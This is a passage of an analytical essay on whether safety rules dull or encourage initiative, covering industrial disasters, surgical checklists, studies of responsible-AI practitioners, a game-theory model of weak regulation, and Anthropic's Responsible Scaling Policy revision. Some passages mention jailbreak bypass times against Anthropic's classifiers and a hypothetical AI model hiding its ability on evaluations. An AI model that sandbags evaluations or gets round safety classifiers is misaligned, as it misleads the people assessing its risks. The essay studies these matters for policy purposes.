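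Finally, the first result may have overstated the checklist's benefit. Haynes and colleagues had no comparison group of hospitals without a checklist, so they could not rule out that other improvements over the same months explained the result. The difference also amounts to fewer than thirty deaths. A later review of 25 studies stated its conclusion in its title, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*.

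The lower starting rate and the lack of a comparison group probably explain a good part of the difference, and box-ticking may explain some of the rest. Neither study measured motives, so they do not show whether surgeons stopped caring about the checklist once the government made it compulsory, which would be a kind of crowding out. They did not measure initiative either. The part of the checklist most likely to encourage it is the team briefing, in which a nurse might raise a concern that is not on the list. Haynes and colleagues could not record how often teams held these briefings, and no other figures are available.

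### Safety work and the safety of work

In *The Bureaucratization of Safety* (2014), Dekker describes how safety in many industries has become a matter of keeping documents and answering to officials. New laws, fear of liability, the use of contractors and cheap data storage encouraged organisations to write more down. Dekker accepts that this reduced harm and made standards more consistent, but he thinks each new layer of bureaucracy achieves less than the last. He also thinks organisations busy with forms and targets are no better at predicting the unexpected and leave their staff less freedom to be creative.

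In 2018, Drew Rae, David Provan and colleagues introduced the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents and activities that exist in the name of safety but do not make the work safer. Clutter builds up when an organisation duplicates a check, applies a rule to jobs it doesn't suit, or specifies more detail than anyone needs. Safety rules are also much easier to add than to remove. A manager who deletes a useless form gains little, and may have to explain the decision if there is an accident.

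Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish "safety work", which is everything an organisation does mainly to manage safety, from the "safety of work", which means that people don't get hurt. Safety work also serves other purposes, such as reassuring customers and regulators, which may be why people keep doing it when it has no effect on accidents. For example, the Nimrod safety case satisfied the ministry's requirement for a document even though it missed the fire risk.

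These papers explain well how useless rules accumulate, but they say less about how much harm those rules do or how to recognise a useless rule in advance. A check that finds nothing for ten years looks useless, but it may be the only thing that would catch a rare and disastrous fault.

### When people ignored the rules

Airline pilots work under some of the most detailed rules in any industry, and flying is extremely safe, which is evidence against any general complaint about procedures. Better engines, navigation and training explain part of this safety, but individual accidents show the danger of skipping a procedure. In August 1987, a Northwest Airlines crew in Detroit took off without extending the wing flaps, and 156 people died. American investigators blamed the crew's failure to run the checklist that would have reminded them to extend the flaps. The cockpit alarm for this mistake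 had no electrical power, so the checklist was the last remaining safeguard.

Piper Alpha partly fits this pattern too. According to a National Academies account, Steve Rae, who survived the disaster, has said that guidelines and practices that already existed could have prevented it. The men who signed permits alone had found a quicker way to finish a shift that usually worked, so they were not passively following rules.

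It is sometimes hard to say whether people broke the rules. In 1999, workers at a nuclear fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, mixed uranium in buckets and poured it into a tank instead of moving it through the approved pipes. This set off a nuclear chain reaction that killed two of them. But the company had written the use of buckets into an unofficial manual, in breach of its licence, so the workers were violating the official procedure while partly following another written one.

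Aviation also leaves room for judgement. American regulations let the pilot in command depart from any flight rule as far as an emergency requires, though the pilot may have to explain the decision afterwards. The crews on Tartan and Claymore apparently had no comparable assurance that they could shut down first and explain later.

### What separated useful rules from empty ones

Investigators in several of these cases thought the people doing the work should have helped write the rules. The RAF's ground crews knew more about leaks than the consultants did, and staff in Haynes and colleagues' hospitals adjusted the checklist to fit their routines. But local knowledge was not enough on Piper Alpha, where the crew's shortcuts disabled the permit system and the fire pumps. Someone who understood what the original rules were for needed to check the crew's changes.

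The cases differ more consistently in whether anyone looked at the work itself. Inspectors on Piper Alpha, auditors of the Nimrod safety case and officials in Ontario all had records that looked satisfactory. Someone who had followed a single permit through a shift change, or stood in an operating theatre, would have learned much more. It also mattered whether a check could reveal a problem. The Nimrod safety case was written to show that the aircraft was safe, whereas a wrong sponge count stops the operation until someone finds the sponge. The Piper Alpha drill also needed a second instruction for when no helicopter could land.

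This list relies heavily on hindsight. Investigators study organisations that have had an accident, and other organisations may have had the same bad paperwork without having an accident. The surgical studies avoid this problem, but they measured patient outcomes and not which features of the checklist affected them.

### How far AI development resembles these industries

AI companies share some of the conditions that produced empty rules. They work to tight schedules, severe accidents are rare enough that past success can look like proof of safety, and the people who write a safety framework are often not the engineers who test the models. The American state laws resemble Cullen's approach because they leave each company to set out how it will manage its own risks. But a British regulator had to accept a safety case before a new platform could operate, while California, New York and Illinois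 do not require a company to get outside approval of its framework before releasing a model. Some AI developers have started writing safety cases, and these could fail as the Nimrod's did if nobody outside the drafting team has reason to challenge them.

The older industries also knew more about their hazards. Engineers have long understood what happens when fuel meets a hot pipe, and a surgical team knows how many sponges it should have at the end of an operation. A competent person who knew what to look for could have found the Nimrod's fault by inspecting the aircraft. AI developers often can't say in advance what a dangerous failure would look like, so even a good checklist will cover a smaller share of what could go wrong, and they depend more on people noticing things that are not on it.

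AI systems also change much faster. The Nimrod safety case took four years to write, for an aircraft that had been flying for three decades. Frontier companies release new models several times a year, and they may learn little about a new model from a test that suited the previous one. Hale and Borys's second model, in which skilled people keep adapting the rules, therefore seems to fit much of this work better, though the fire pumps on Piper Alpha show why somebody should review each adaptation.

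AI developers have more time to decide than the men on Piper Alpha, who had only minutes, in smoke and without working communications. An engineer who finds a strange test score a week before a release can take a few days to rerun the test and ask a colleague. An overseer watching an AI agent at work may have much less time, and may be more like the crew on Tartan, who could see that something was badly wrong but did not know whether they were allowed to intervene.

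## Do written policies make AI developers do more or less?

Researchers have recently interviewed and surveyed thousands of people who build AI products. Most of these studies concern "responsible AI", the industry's name for work on fairness, privacy, transparency and safety, and most participants work on ordinary commercial products, not frontier models. They still resemble the engineers affected by AI safety laws more than surgeons or oil workers do. Participants whose companies have written policies generally report doing more than those whose companies don't, but it is much harder to tell whether the policies are the reason.

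### Product managers with and without a policy

Engineers tend to assume that ethical decisions are up to product managers, because product managers control what ships. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) asked product managers for their own view, interviewing 25 in the United States and surveying 303 people in product management and related jobs in several countries. Participants had to use generative AI at work or build it into products, so someone who wrote marketing copy with a chatbot could take part. Google funded the research.

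Asked about difficulties, 76.57% of survey respondents chose a lack of clarity about what responsibility looks like. The exact figure is doubtful because 27.39% chose "none" from the same list, and the two figures add up to more than 100%. But the next most common difficulty, a lack of resources or tools, was far behind at 46%, and the interviews give the same impression. An interviewee the researchers call Jae said that many people "don't know what to test" or why they need to.

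Some interviewees, usually at larger companies with specialised teams, assumed that somebody else had dealt with the matter. One of them, Peter, described the many teams and the bureaucracy a product went through before launch, and concluded, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". This diffusion of responsibility occurred at a company that seems to have had plenty of procedure. Smith and colleagues attribute the problem to a lack of clear guidance for product teams. On that reading, Peter relied on his colleagues because none of the approval steps made clear what he had to check himself.

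People whose company had a policy on generative AI were more likely to report each of the eight responsible practices in the survey. After adjusting for company size and industry, their odds of reporting audits of AI tools were 2.20 times higher, and their odds of reporting adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, were 14.44 times higher. Written principles and a public commitment from company leaders were also associated with higher odds of each practice, with odds ratios of up to about 7.

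The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so they differ from its probability. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of people without a policy do adversarial testing. Their odds are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 14.44 gives odds of 0.76, or a probability of 43%. People with a policy would be between eight and nine times as likely to do the testing, not fourteen times. The difference is smaller for audits. If 20% of people without a policy did audits, an odds ratio of 2.20 would raise that to 35%. The figure of 14.44 is probably also imprecise, since only 14.2% of respondents, or about 43 people, reported any adversarial testing.

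The survey ran only once, and the same people reported both what their company had and what they did. A company that has decided to take testing seriously may hire testers and write a policy in the same month, and Smith and colleagues suggest that something like this could explain the largest figures. People who test AI systems for a living are also more likely to know whether a policy exists. Respondents who want to look responsible may answer yes to every item on both lists.

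All eight practices were familiar ones, such as bias testing and training courses, so the survey mostly measured diligence. The practice closest to initiative was asking about a model or its data to understand what might go wrong. About 38% of respondents did this, and it was more common where there was a policy. This is mild evidence that having a policy doesn't stop people from asking questions, although some may have asked because the policy required it.

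In their survey, Smith and colleagues also separate practices that one person can carry out with few resources from those that need specialists, tools and other teams. For example, a manager can read a supplier's terms of service alone but needs other people to carry out an audit. Clear incentives from the company were associated with more of every practice in the second group, but not reliably with two in the first, protecting private data and documenting how a system works. In the interviews, Jae said that promotions depended on shipping products, so stopping a launch without saying how to proceed was a "disaster". Another interviewee, Arjun, thought that committed leadership "frees everyone else in the organization to say the thing they're worried about". If he is right, a policy that leaders visibly support could encourage an engineer to mention an odd test result that the policy doesn't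 cover.

Smith and colleagues conclude that product managers see themselves more as "guardrails" who uphold standards set above them than as "gatekeepers" with independent authority. They also note that if engineers think product managers decide about ethics, and product managers think executives do, it is hard to say who ultimately takes responsibility. But the study does not show that policies took authority away from these managers, who may never have had much, since they could rarely carry out the expensive practices without backing.

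### From lone advocates to formal roles

In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of AI practitioners, dated from 2019 to August 2025, to look for change over time. In the early studies, responsible AI depended on a few people who happened to care about it. Developers discovered biases "by happenstance" or started checking for them after an informal conversation. Some had instructions to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" rather than to look for problems. Since about 2023, researchers have more often found specialised jobs, in-house testing procedures and review committees.

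Voria and colleagues, one of the teams in the review, found that fairness testing had become "habitual" for some developers, especially where their organisation helped them to learn the tools. Formal support seems to have helped create a habit where there was often none before, whereas Oakeshott expected conscious rules to wear away the habits that guide people.

Company policies and laws also influenced what practitioners noticed. Several people in Britain and the United States said they first realised that responsible AI mattered when their employer introduced a policy on it. In continental Europe, people more often mentioned the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. Four surveys asked practitioners to rank concerns, and privacy came first in all of them, though the order after that varied. Privacy also has the best-established law behind it, so the law has probably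 directed people's attention. The rankings can't show whether people added privacy to their other concerns or neglected something else as a result.

Practitioners also used regulation to get support from their managers. According to the review, they often cited the risk of breaking a law to show that responsible AI work was a condition of doing business, and even laws not yet in force could lead a company to hire people and write policies. In *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine AI practitioners, several of whom wanted standardised oversight, partly because they kept having to defend fairness work against deadlines and budgets. However, people who ask for a rule may not do any more once they have it.

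The review also contains plenty of support for the opposing view. Documentation had become a formal task at many companies, and some counted its quality towards staff performance targets, but practitioners worried that it was turning into a compliance exercise. Studies of finance, recruitment and healthcare found organisations that formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. Many practitioners blamed a lack of time and staff. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than other development work. An engineer who has one afternoon for a task that needs two weeks will probably just fill in the form, even if she cares about the result.

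Official tools can also make people less suspicious than they should be. In a 2020 experiment that the review describes, Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists placed too much trust in charts meant to explain a model's behaviour. They did not fully understand the charts, and used them to explain away behaviour that should have worried them. An engineer who ran an approved tool on the strange scores from the "audit" folder might do the same, and end up more confident than she would have been without it.

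Only two of the 161 papers reported controlled experiments, while 106 relied on interviews. Interviews can show how people understand their work, but a developer who says that a policy made her more careful can't know what she would have done without it. Public scandals, new laws and a growing number of specialists arrived in the same years as the policies. Researchers may also have changed whom they interviewed, since it became easier to find people with "responsible AI" in their job title. In one study in the review, Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought that the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously. But the study had no comparison group of similar people at companies that hadn't introduced policies.

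Deng and colleagues also note that few of the studies cover generative AI and call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Company documents record those companies' experience with their own safety frameworks better than studies of their staff do.

### What happens when developers see a rule or a form

An older experiment on software developers in general tested the simplest form of written guidance, a code of ethics. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 students and 105 professional developers eleven short scenarios that each called for an ethical decision. They asked some participants to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, and did not show it to the others. They found no effect on participants' decisions.

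This result is sometimes taken to show that codes are useless, but it also doesn't support the idea that reading a rule makes people less thoughtful, since those who saw the code did no worse. The study was a weak test of both claims. Participants read a general text once and then dealt with imaginary cases, without a deadline, a manager or any consequence for ignoring the code. By contrast, the students in the Siena token game, who did respond to an obligation, had been given an exact minimum for the decision they were making.

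For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) spent about 22 hours in 2023 watching meetings at a technology organisation that was trying to introduce responsible AI. Its governance team had written templates and training material, and coached staff individually, but most of the data scientists still ignored the templates. One data scientist completed only the part about data sources, which helped with what she was doing that day, and skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another team filled in its templates after the work was over to show clients it had complied. One data scientist, asked by the researchers about possible concerns with a project, immediately said there were none.

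The templates don't seem to have reduced anyone's initiative at this organisation. Nahar and colleagues suspect that staff associated responsible AI with news stories about race and gender, so they thought it irrelevant to their own projects. One developer said she would use the templates only if the organisation made them compulsory, which fits the hypothesis that people act when a rule requires it. But a requirement alone might have led teams to fill in the forms afterwards, as one team did. The study covered a single organisation, and the researchers relied on notes because they could not record the meetings.

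They then ran an experiment with 29 practitioners, most of whom had no special commitment to responsible AI. Each participant examined one of their own projects using part of a Microsoft form that asks who might be harmed and how. They completed one section without help and another with two short stories about harm their system might cause. Some participants, chosen at random, got ordinary stories that a language model had written in a single step. The others got stories from a longer process designed to make them concrete, severe and surprising.

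| | Ordinary stories | Vivid stories |
|---|---|---|
| Average time without stories | 7.5 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Average time with stories | 8.3 minutes | 16.6 minutes |
| New categories of harm per person | 0.31 | 1.38 |

The form asked the same kind of question throughout, but participants put far more thought into it after reading a vivid story about their own product. One, who worked on code generation, first said the societal harms in his field were very low, then spent two minutes on the first part of the form and listed nothing. After reading the stories, he called one implausible but accepted that his system might serve programmers badly if their code was not in English.

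Seven of the participants worked at companies where harm assessments were already compulsory. The three who saw ordinary stories listed only obvious harms, and one asked, "Okay, is this the end of it?" The four who saw vivid stories went beyond these, and some found gaps in their own work. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that years of compulsory forms had not destroyed people's ability to think about harm, since a couple of stories were enough to prompt it. These people may have learned that a short answer was enough. Participants also knew that a researcher was listening to them think aloud, and an hour of that does not show what they would do in routine work with a release due.

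### A mandate that narrows the question, or backs a refusal

In most of these studies, commercial pressure could explain why people did little. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) studied a field where nearly everyone is committed to a cause. They interviewed 14 people who build, study or govern AI systems meant to combat human trafficking.

E, who investigates trafficking with data from the dark web and other sources, said, "I only care about GDPR as I protect the data that I have". For E, responsible AI meant labelling, auditing and validating data to make the results reliable. It had little to do with whether anyone should have collected the data at all, and E left the final decision to the courts. L, a technology developer, thought that ethical questions were the responsibility of whoever applied a technology, not whoever created it. Both recognised an ethical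 question but left it for someone else to deal with later.

E's case looks like a good example of someone treating a rule as the limit of what they need to care about, but E also argued on moral grounds that finding exploited people mattered more than privacy. Someone with that conviction might have collected just as much data without any privacy law, and protected it less carefully.

G's case suggests the opposite. G worked with information about trafficking victims at an international organisation and refused to share it with the police. Do-Ngoc and Carmel argue that the unit's mandate to protect victims legitimised a refusal that other people might have contested. A rule might similarly give standing to an engineer who wants to delay a release.

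Other interviewees showed initiative, or wanted to, without any such rule. B's team was developing a tool to identify workers at risk, and frontline staff wanted it to store photographs so they could tell apart people with similar names. The team left photographs out because it decided they would put the workers in too much danger. B said the team could take this kind of care because a research institute gave it the "luxury of time". D wanted to get to know the intended users of a tool for assessing the risk of forced labour, but D's fellowship provided neither the money nor the authority to do so, and D eventually lost motivation. These are the interviewees' own accounts, but time and a clear mandate seem to have mattered at least as much as how strongly anyone felt about trafficking.

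### Decoupling and New York City's hiring law

Sociologists call a lasting gap between an organisation's written policy and its daily practice "decoupling". Jill, whom Smith and colleagues interviewed, said that if you compared any company's lofty documents with what it did, you would find "a void in between".

A gap between a company's written policies and its practice can last for years without anyone intending to deceive. Deng and colleagues draw on the sociologist Lauren Edelman's research into how American companies responded to anti-discrimination law. The law was vague about what employers had to do, so they set up personnel offices and complaint procedures. Courts came to accept these as evidence of diligence, even where the treatment of employees had not changed. Companies then had a sound legal reason to keep their procedures, but much less reason to find out whether they worked.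 Deng and colleagues suggest that the same may be happening in responsible AI. Laws that require companies to publish a safety framework could encourage this if officials judge a company mainly by whether its document is complete.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, shows that a company can avoid even the paperwork. Employers who use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote must have the tools independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tools. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13.

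The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer that published nothing might not use such a tool, might be ignoring the law, or might have concluded that its recruiters still made the real decisions. An outsider can't tell which, so the researchers call the result "null compliance" rather than non-compliance. If many employers did use such tools, somebody at those companies probably thought hard about whether the law applied to them, but not about whether the tools were fair.

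SB 53 is harder to avoid in this way because its thresholds for computing power and revenue are easier to check than whether a recruiter decided independently. But a developer covered by the law can still write an undemanding framework.

### How a weak rule could make AI less safe

Local Law 144 places its duties on the employers that use hiring tools, not the companies that make them. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use game theory to show that a weak rule that applies only to downstream firms can make the final product less safe, even if every firm obeys it.

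Their model has two firms. A developer builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. In the simplest version, the firms care only about profit, and safety is a single number that either of them can raise by spending money. They act in this order:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
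2. The two firms agree on how to divide the revenue.
3. The developer brings the model up to some level of safety, or drops out.
4. The specialist makes the product safer still, leaves it as it is, or drops out.
5. The product earns revenue in proportion to its final safety, and the firms share it.

If the developer reaches safety level *b*₀ and the specialist raises it to *b*₁, the developer's profit is *δrb*₁ − *c*₀*b*₀² and the specialist's is (1 − *δ*)*rb*₁ − *c*₁(*b*₁ − *b*₀)². The developer's share of the revenue is *δ*, the revenue for each unit of safety is *r*, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ determine the firms' costs. The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the last. The table shows three cases in which *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ are all 1 and the firms split the revenue equally.

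| | No rule | Specialist must reach 0.40 | Developer must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety the developer provides | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Safety the specialist adds | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Final safety | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Developer's profit | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, each firm adds safety until a further improvement would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue, so each contributes 0.25. If the developer contributed nothing, the specialist would still add only 0.25, and the developer's half of the revenue from such an unsafe product would be 0.125. The developer therefore does better by investing.

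Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.40, which is below the 0.50 it already reaches. The developer now knows that if it contributes nothing, the specialist will make up the whole 0.40, because doing so still earns the specialist a small profit. The developer would then get 0.20 without spending anything, slightly more than before. It therefore stops investing, and the product's safety level falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

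The effect depends on the rule being weak. With these numbers, a minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer earns more by investing as before. A minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety. A minimum above 0.50 can't reduce safety as long as both firms stay in business, because the specialist has to exceed the level the product would have reached without the rule. A minimum of 0.60, for example, would raise final safety to 0.60, though it would leave the specialist with almost no profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this simple kind where both firms receive part of the revenue, some weak rule on the specialist will reduce safety.

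Suitable rules on both firms can have the opposite effect. In the last column of the table, final safety doubles and both firms earn more. The firms could agree to this without a regulator, but once the developer had provided 0.50, the specialist would earn more by adding 0.25 than the 0.50 it had promised. The developer would expect this and invest less from the start. A rule that binds both firms works as a commitment device because it lets each rely on the other. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

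They also simulated a version in which firms choose both how safe and how capable to make a product. In one example with three specialists, a rule on the specialists alone made two of the three products less safe, while a rule on the developer alone made all three slightly safer. The California and New York laws are closer to the rule on the developer, since they apply to the companies that train the largest models. But they don't fully match the simulation, because they set no minimum level of safety.

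The developer in the model behaves rather like Peter, who trusted that his colleagues had already approved the product. It does less because the specialist now has a duty to do more. Fines don't crowd out the developer's moral motivation, since the model doesn't give it any. The developer can safely do less only if it can count on the specialist to comply, and the model assumes penalties strict enough to guarantee that. If compliance were as hard to verify as it is under Local Law 144, the developer would be taking a risk by leaving safety to the specialist.

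The model also assumes that buyers pay more for a safer product and that either firm can supply the missing safety, but neither is always true. Customers may not notice a rare but catastrophic danger, so the developer might have had little reason to invest in preventing it even before the rule. A specialist that adapts an AI model for medical screening can test how well the model reads scans, but it may be unable to find or remove dangerous abilities from the original training. If the developer did not address those abilities, a rule on the specialist would not produce even the minimum safety it required.

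## What happened when frontier AI companies bound themselves to safety rules?

Anthropic has had a safety framework for longer than any other AI company. In February 2026 it rewrote the framework and dropped its best-known promise, which was to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, published a long account of how the old version had affected the company's work. His account contains evidence for both rival hypotheses, and events over the next ten months tested some of his claims.

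### How the Responsible Scaling Policy worked

Anthropic wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when language models were mostly chat programs, to prepare for dangers that did not exist yet but might appear quickly. It used if-then commitments, as it explained when it announced version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026). If a model passed a capability threshold, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

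If the safeguards were not ready in time, the policy committed Anthropic to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" until it could comply. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces an exception to this rule through the policy's versions. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was broader: Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones, though it would then have to press the American government to regulate.

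Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution in May 2025, in a situation the policy had not anticipated. The thresholds were supposed to show when a model had become dangerous. By then, however, Anthropic's models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had come out by the time such studies finished.

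### What the policy got people to do

Karnofsky (2026) has a personal stake in the subject of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its version, and began pushing for the rewrite a month later. He is also married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He therefore had reasons to emphasise the old policy's faults, but some of those faults were his own, and he also credits the policy with real achievements.

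The clearest achievement was in defending against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic's researchers developed classifiers, programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers for dangerous content. Many other people then had to cooperate. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep them fast and cheap to run. Someone had to handle complaints when the classifiers blocked harmless questions, and decide which customers could have an exemption. Partner companies that offered Anthropic's models had to run the same classifiers. Most of these people were busy with other work and had their own opinions about what was dangerous.

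Karnofsky believes that without the company's safety policy, some staff would have made preventing jailbreaks a priority and others would not, leaving the protection weak because so many things have to go right. With the policy, an employee who needed help from another team could point to a goal the company had announced publicly. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance with the policy, also met people from many departments to coordinate the work. Karnofsky thinks the policy worked mostly because everyone knew the leadership supported the goal, and relatively little because of the threat of a pause. This resembles the experiments in which a stated obligation made people more cooperative even though they lost almost nothing by breaking it.

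Karnofsky can't know what Anthropic would have done without the policy, and he is unsure whether jailbreaks deserved so much effort. In the discussion of Karnofsky's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, doubted that the protections made much difference. He estimated that someone could bypass them in about ten hours. His main example involved a chemical weapon, which the protections did not cover at the time. One of the testers replied that a later method for getting past the biological filters had taken about 40 hours, and that Anthropic had fixed the weakness. Forty hours is not long for somebody planning an attack, but repeated attempts would give the company a chance to notice the activity.

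When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it wanted to show its board and the public why it believed it met the standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the resulting safeguards report, says that collecting the information in one place revealed the biggest weaknesses and which parts of the argument mattered most. After the report was finished, when staff discussed changing a classifier or granting an exemption, somebody would often point out that they would have to explain it in the next update. The report did not prohibit such changes, but the need to explain them later influenced the decisions.

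A rule can lead a company to build a safeguard without ensuring that the safeguard keeps working. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and revised a past risk rating as a result, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The gap affected the protections that Karnofsky counts as the policy's main success.

### Security work that followed the wording

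The policy's effect on security was less clearly good. ASL-3 required Anthropic to protect its model weights, so the company hired more security staff and focused on a few measures. The most prominent was a limit on how much data can leave its computers, which makes it harder to steal a large file such as a frontier model's weights. Karnofsky thinks the limit was a reasonable bet, but he worries that the company neglected "unsexy" security work, the many small improvements that help against many kinds of attacks.

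This fits the worry that people attend to what a rule lists, but the effect is milder than the passivity hypothesis predicts. The security staff did more work than they otherwise would have, though some of it may have been misdirected. Karnofsky adds that safety-minded employees do much of the work that such policies create, so a poorly chosen requirement takes time from the people most likely to notice other dangers. He also warns that if a requirement seems unreasonable to the people carrying it out, they may work hard to meet its literal terms and forget its purpose.

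Staff disagreed about what the text of the ASL-3 security standard required. Some thought Anthropic had to stop a technically skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, while others thought the standard excluded such people. Karnofsky believes Anthropic probably met the easier standard even without the limit on outgoing data, and that it could not have met the harder one in the time it had.

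### Pressure to find that a model was below the threshold

The next thresholds caused more serious trouble. Staff generally understood that once models passed them, Anthropic would have to protect the models' weights from state-backed hackers. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would pass them within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve such security in that time without pausing development or restricting the models so much that it would amount to a pause.

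Karnofsky says that the urgency of the work on ASL-3 then disappeared. Teams could attempt long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or make gradual improvements and hope that the thresholds were still far off. Meanwhile, the people assessing the models knew that finding a dangerous capability could badly damage the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. But he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

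Suppose the engineer with the strange scores from the "audit" folder worked under this policy. If the model is hiding its ability, its true score may be above the threshold, and pursuing the question could halt the company's main project. Colleagues who would normally welcome a careful second look now have a strong reason to prefer the innocent explanation. Because the evidence is ambiguous, they can act on that preference without lying, simply by asking for more evidence.

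In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz quotes Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who also thinks the original approach distorted incentives and people's judgement of the evidence. But Thomas and Karnofsky both supported the new version, and neither gives an example of an assessment that came out wrong. Their testimony is good evidence that people felt the pressure, but much weaker evidence of its effects.

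### Ambitious, achievable and beneficial

Karnofsky concludes that a commitment is most effective at pushing a company to act when the target is ambitious but achievable, and when reaching it would clearly be good for safety. The table shows whether the targets he discusses were ambitious and achievable.

| Target | Ambitious? | Achievable? | Result, by Karnofsky's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to jailbreaks on selected weapons topics | Yes | Yes | Many teams cooperated and protection improved |
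| ASL-3 security, excluding skilled insiders | Not very | Yes | Anthropic probably met it, even without its most prominent new measure |
| ASL-3 security, including skilled insiders | Yes | Not in the time available | Staff were confused about the goal |
| Safeguards for the next thresholds | Yes | Not without something like a pause | Urgency faded and assessments came under pressure |

The original targets were based on what would make the risk low, without considering whether a company could meet them. Karnofsky compares this to a five-kilometre race, in which a runner will finish faster by trying for a personal record than for a world record. On the third condition, he says moderate resistance to jailbreaks on many topics might have been better than high resistance on a few, even though high resistance sounds good.

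His advice fits the cases, but they are few, all from one company, and he classified them after he knew the results. He says, for instance, that resistance to jailbreaks "turned out" to be achievable. Habryka recalls telling Anthropic employees that no company in its position could keep out state-backed hackers, and being told that he lacked experience and should defer to the company's head of security. If he remembers correctly, the people setting such targets can be confidently wrong about what is achievable, and their colleagues can be less willing to listen to doubts about a rule when an official expert backs it.

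Whether a security target is achievable also depends on what a company is willing to give up. Karnofsky says a long pause could have made security against state attackers possible. He rejects a pause because he thinks competitors would go ahead anyway, and he openly weighs risk reduction against what he calls "business pain". Someone who thinks the danger is greater, or that a pause by one company would persuade governments to act, could accept his three conditions and still consider the old target achievable.

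### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released on February 24, 2026, separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still commits to keeping the ASL-3 protections, but security against state-backed thieves is now a recommendation for the industry, and Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones, whereas it now starts from weaker safeguards and will add stronger ones if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

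Two kinds of public document are supposed to replace the pressure that the old promise created. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals with dates, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall risk from Anthropic's models, including some that it uses only internally. Karnofsky expects people to write more honestly when a bad finding does not automatically stop the company. A Risk Report has to describe the risk, but it doesn't have to conclude that the company has met a standard.

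Anthropic's representatives gave somewhat different reasons for the change. Karnofsky says it was mainly meant to correct design flaws. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A better-designed commitment might last if Karnofsky is right, but if competition was the main cause, Anthropic would probably abandon any commitment that became burdensome enough.

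California's SB 53 may also have made the revision more attractive. The state had begun to enforce companies' own frameworks less than two months earlier, which gave Anthropic a reason to promise less. But Anthropic published a separate document to comply with the law, and SB 53 can't have started the revision, because Karnofsky began pushing for it in February 2025, seven months before the governor signed the bill.

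### Had the company ever bound itself?

After the revision, Habryka raised a practical version of Schauer's doubt about rules that one decision-maker both makes and applies. He argued that the old policy never really stated when Anthropic would pause, because the decision depended on whether its leaders thought pausing was a good idea, and they could change the policy if they didn't. He compared this to a website that promises never to share private messages, then amends its privacy policy and shares them.

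Karnofsky rejects the claim that Anthropic could change the policy at any time, because changing it took a year of hard work. He wants revisions to be somewhat easier, but still scrutinized for whether they are improvements. His account also shows that the policy changed what people did. Anthropic could have weakened ASL-3 when the classifiers became a nuisance to customers, but it built them anyway.

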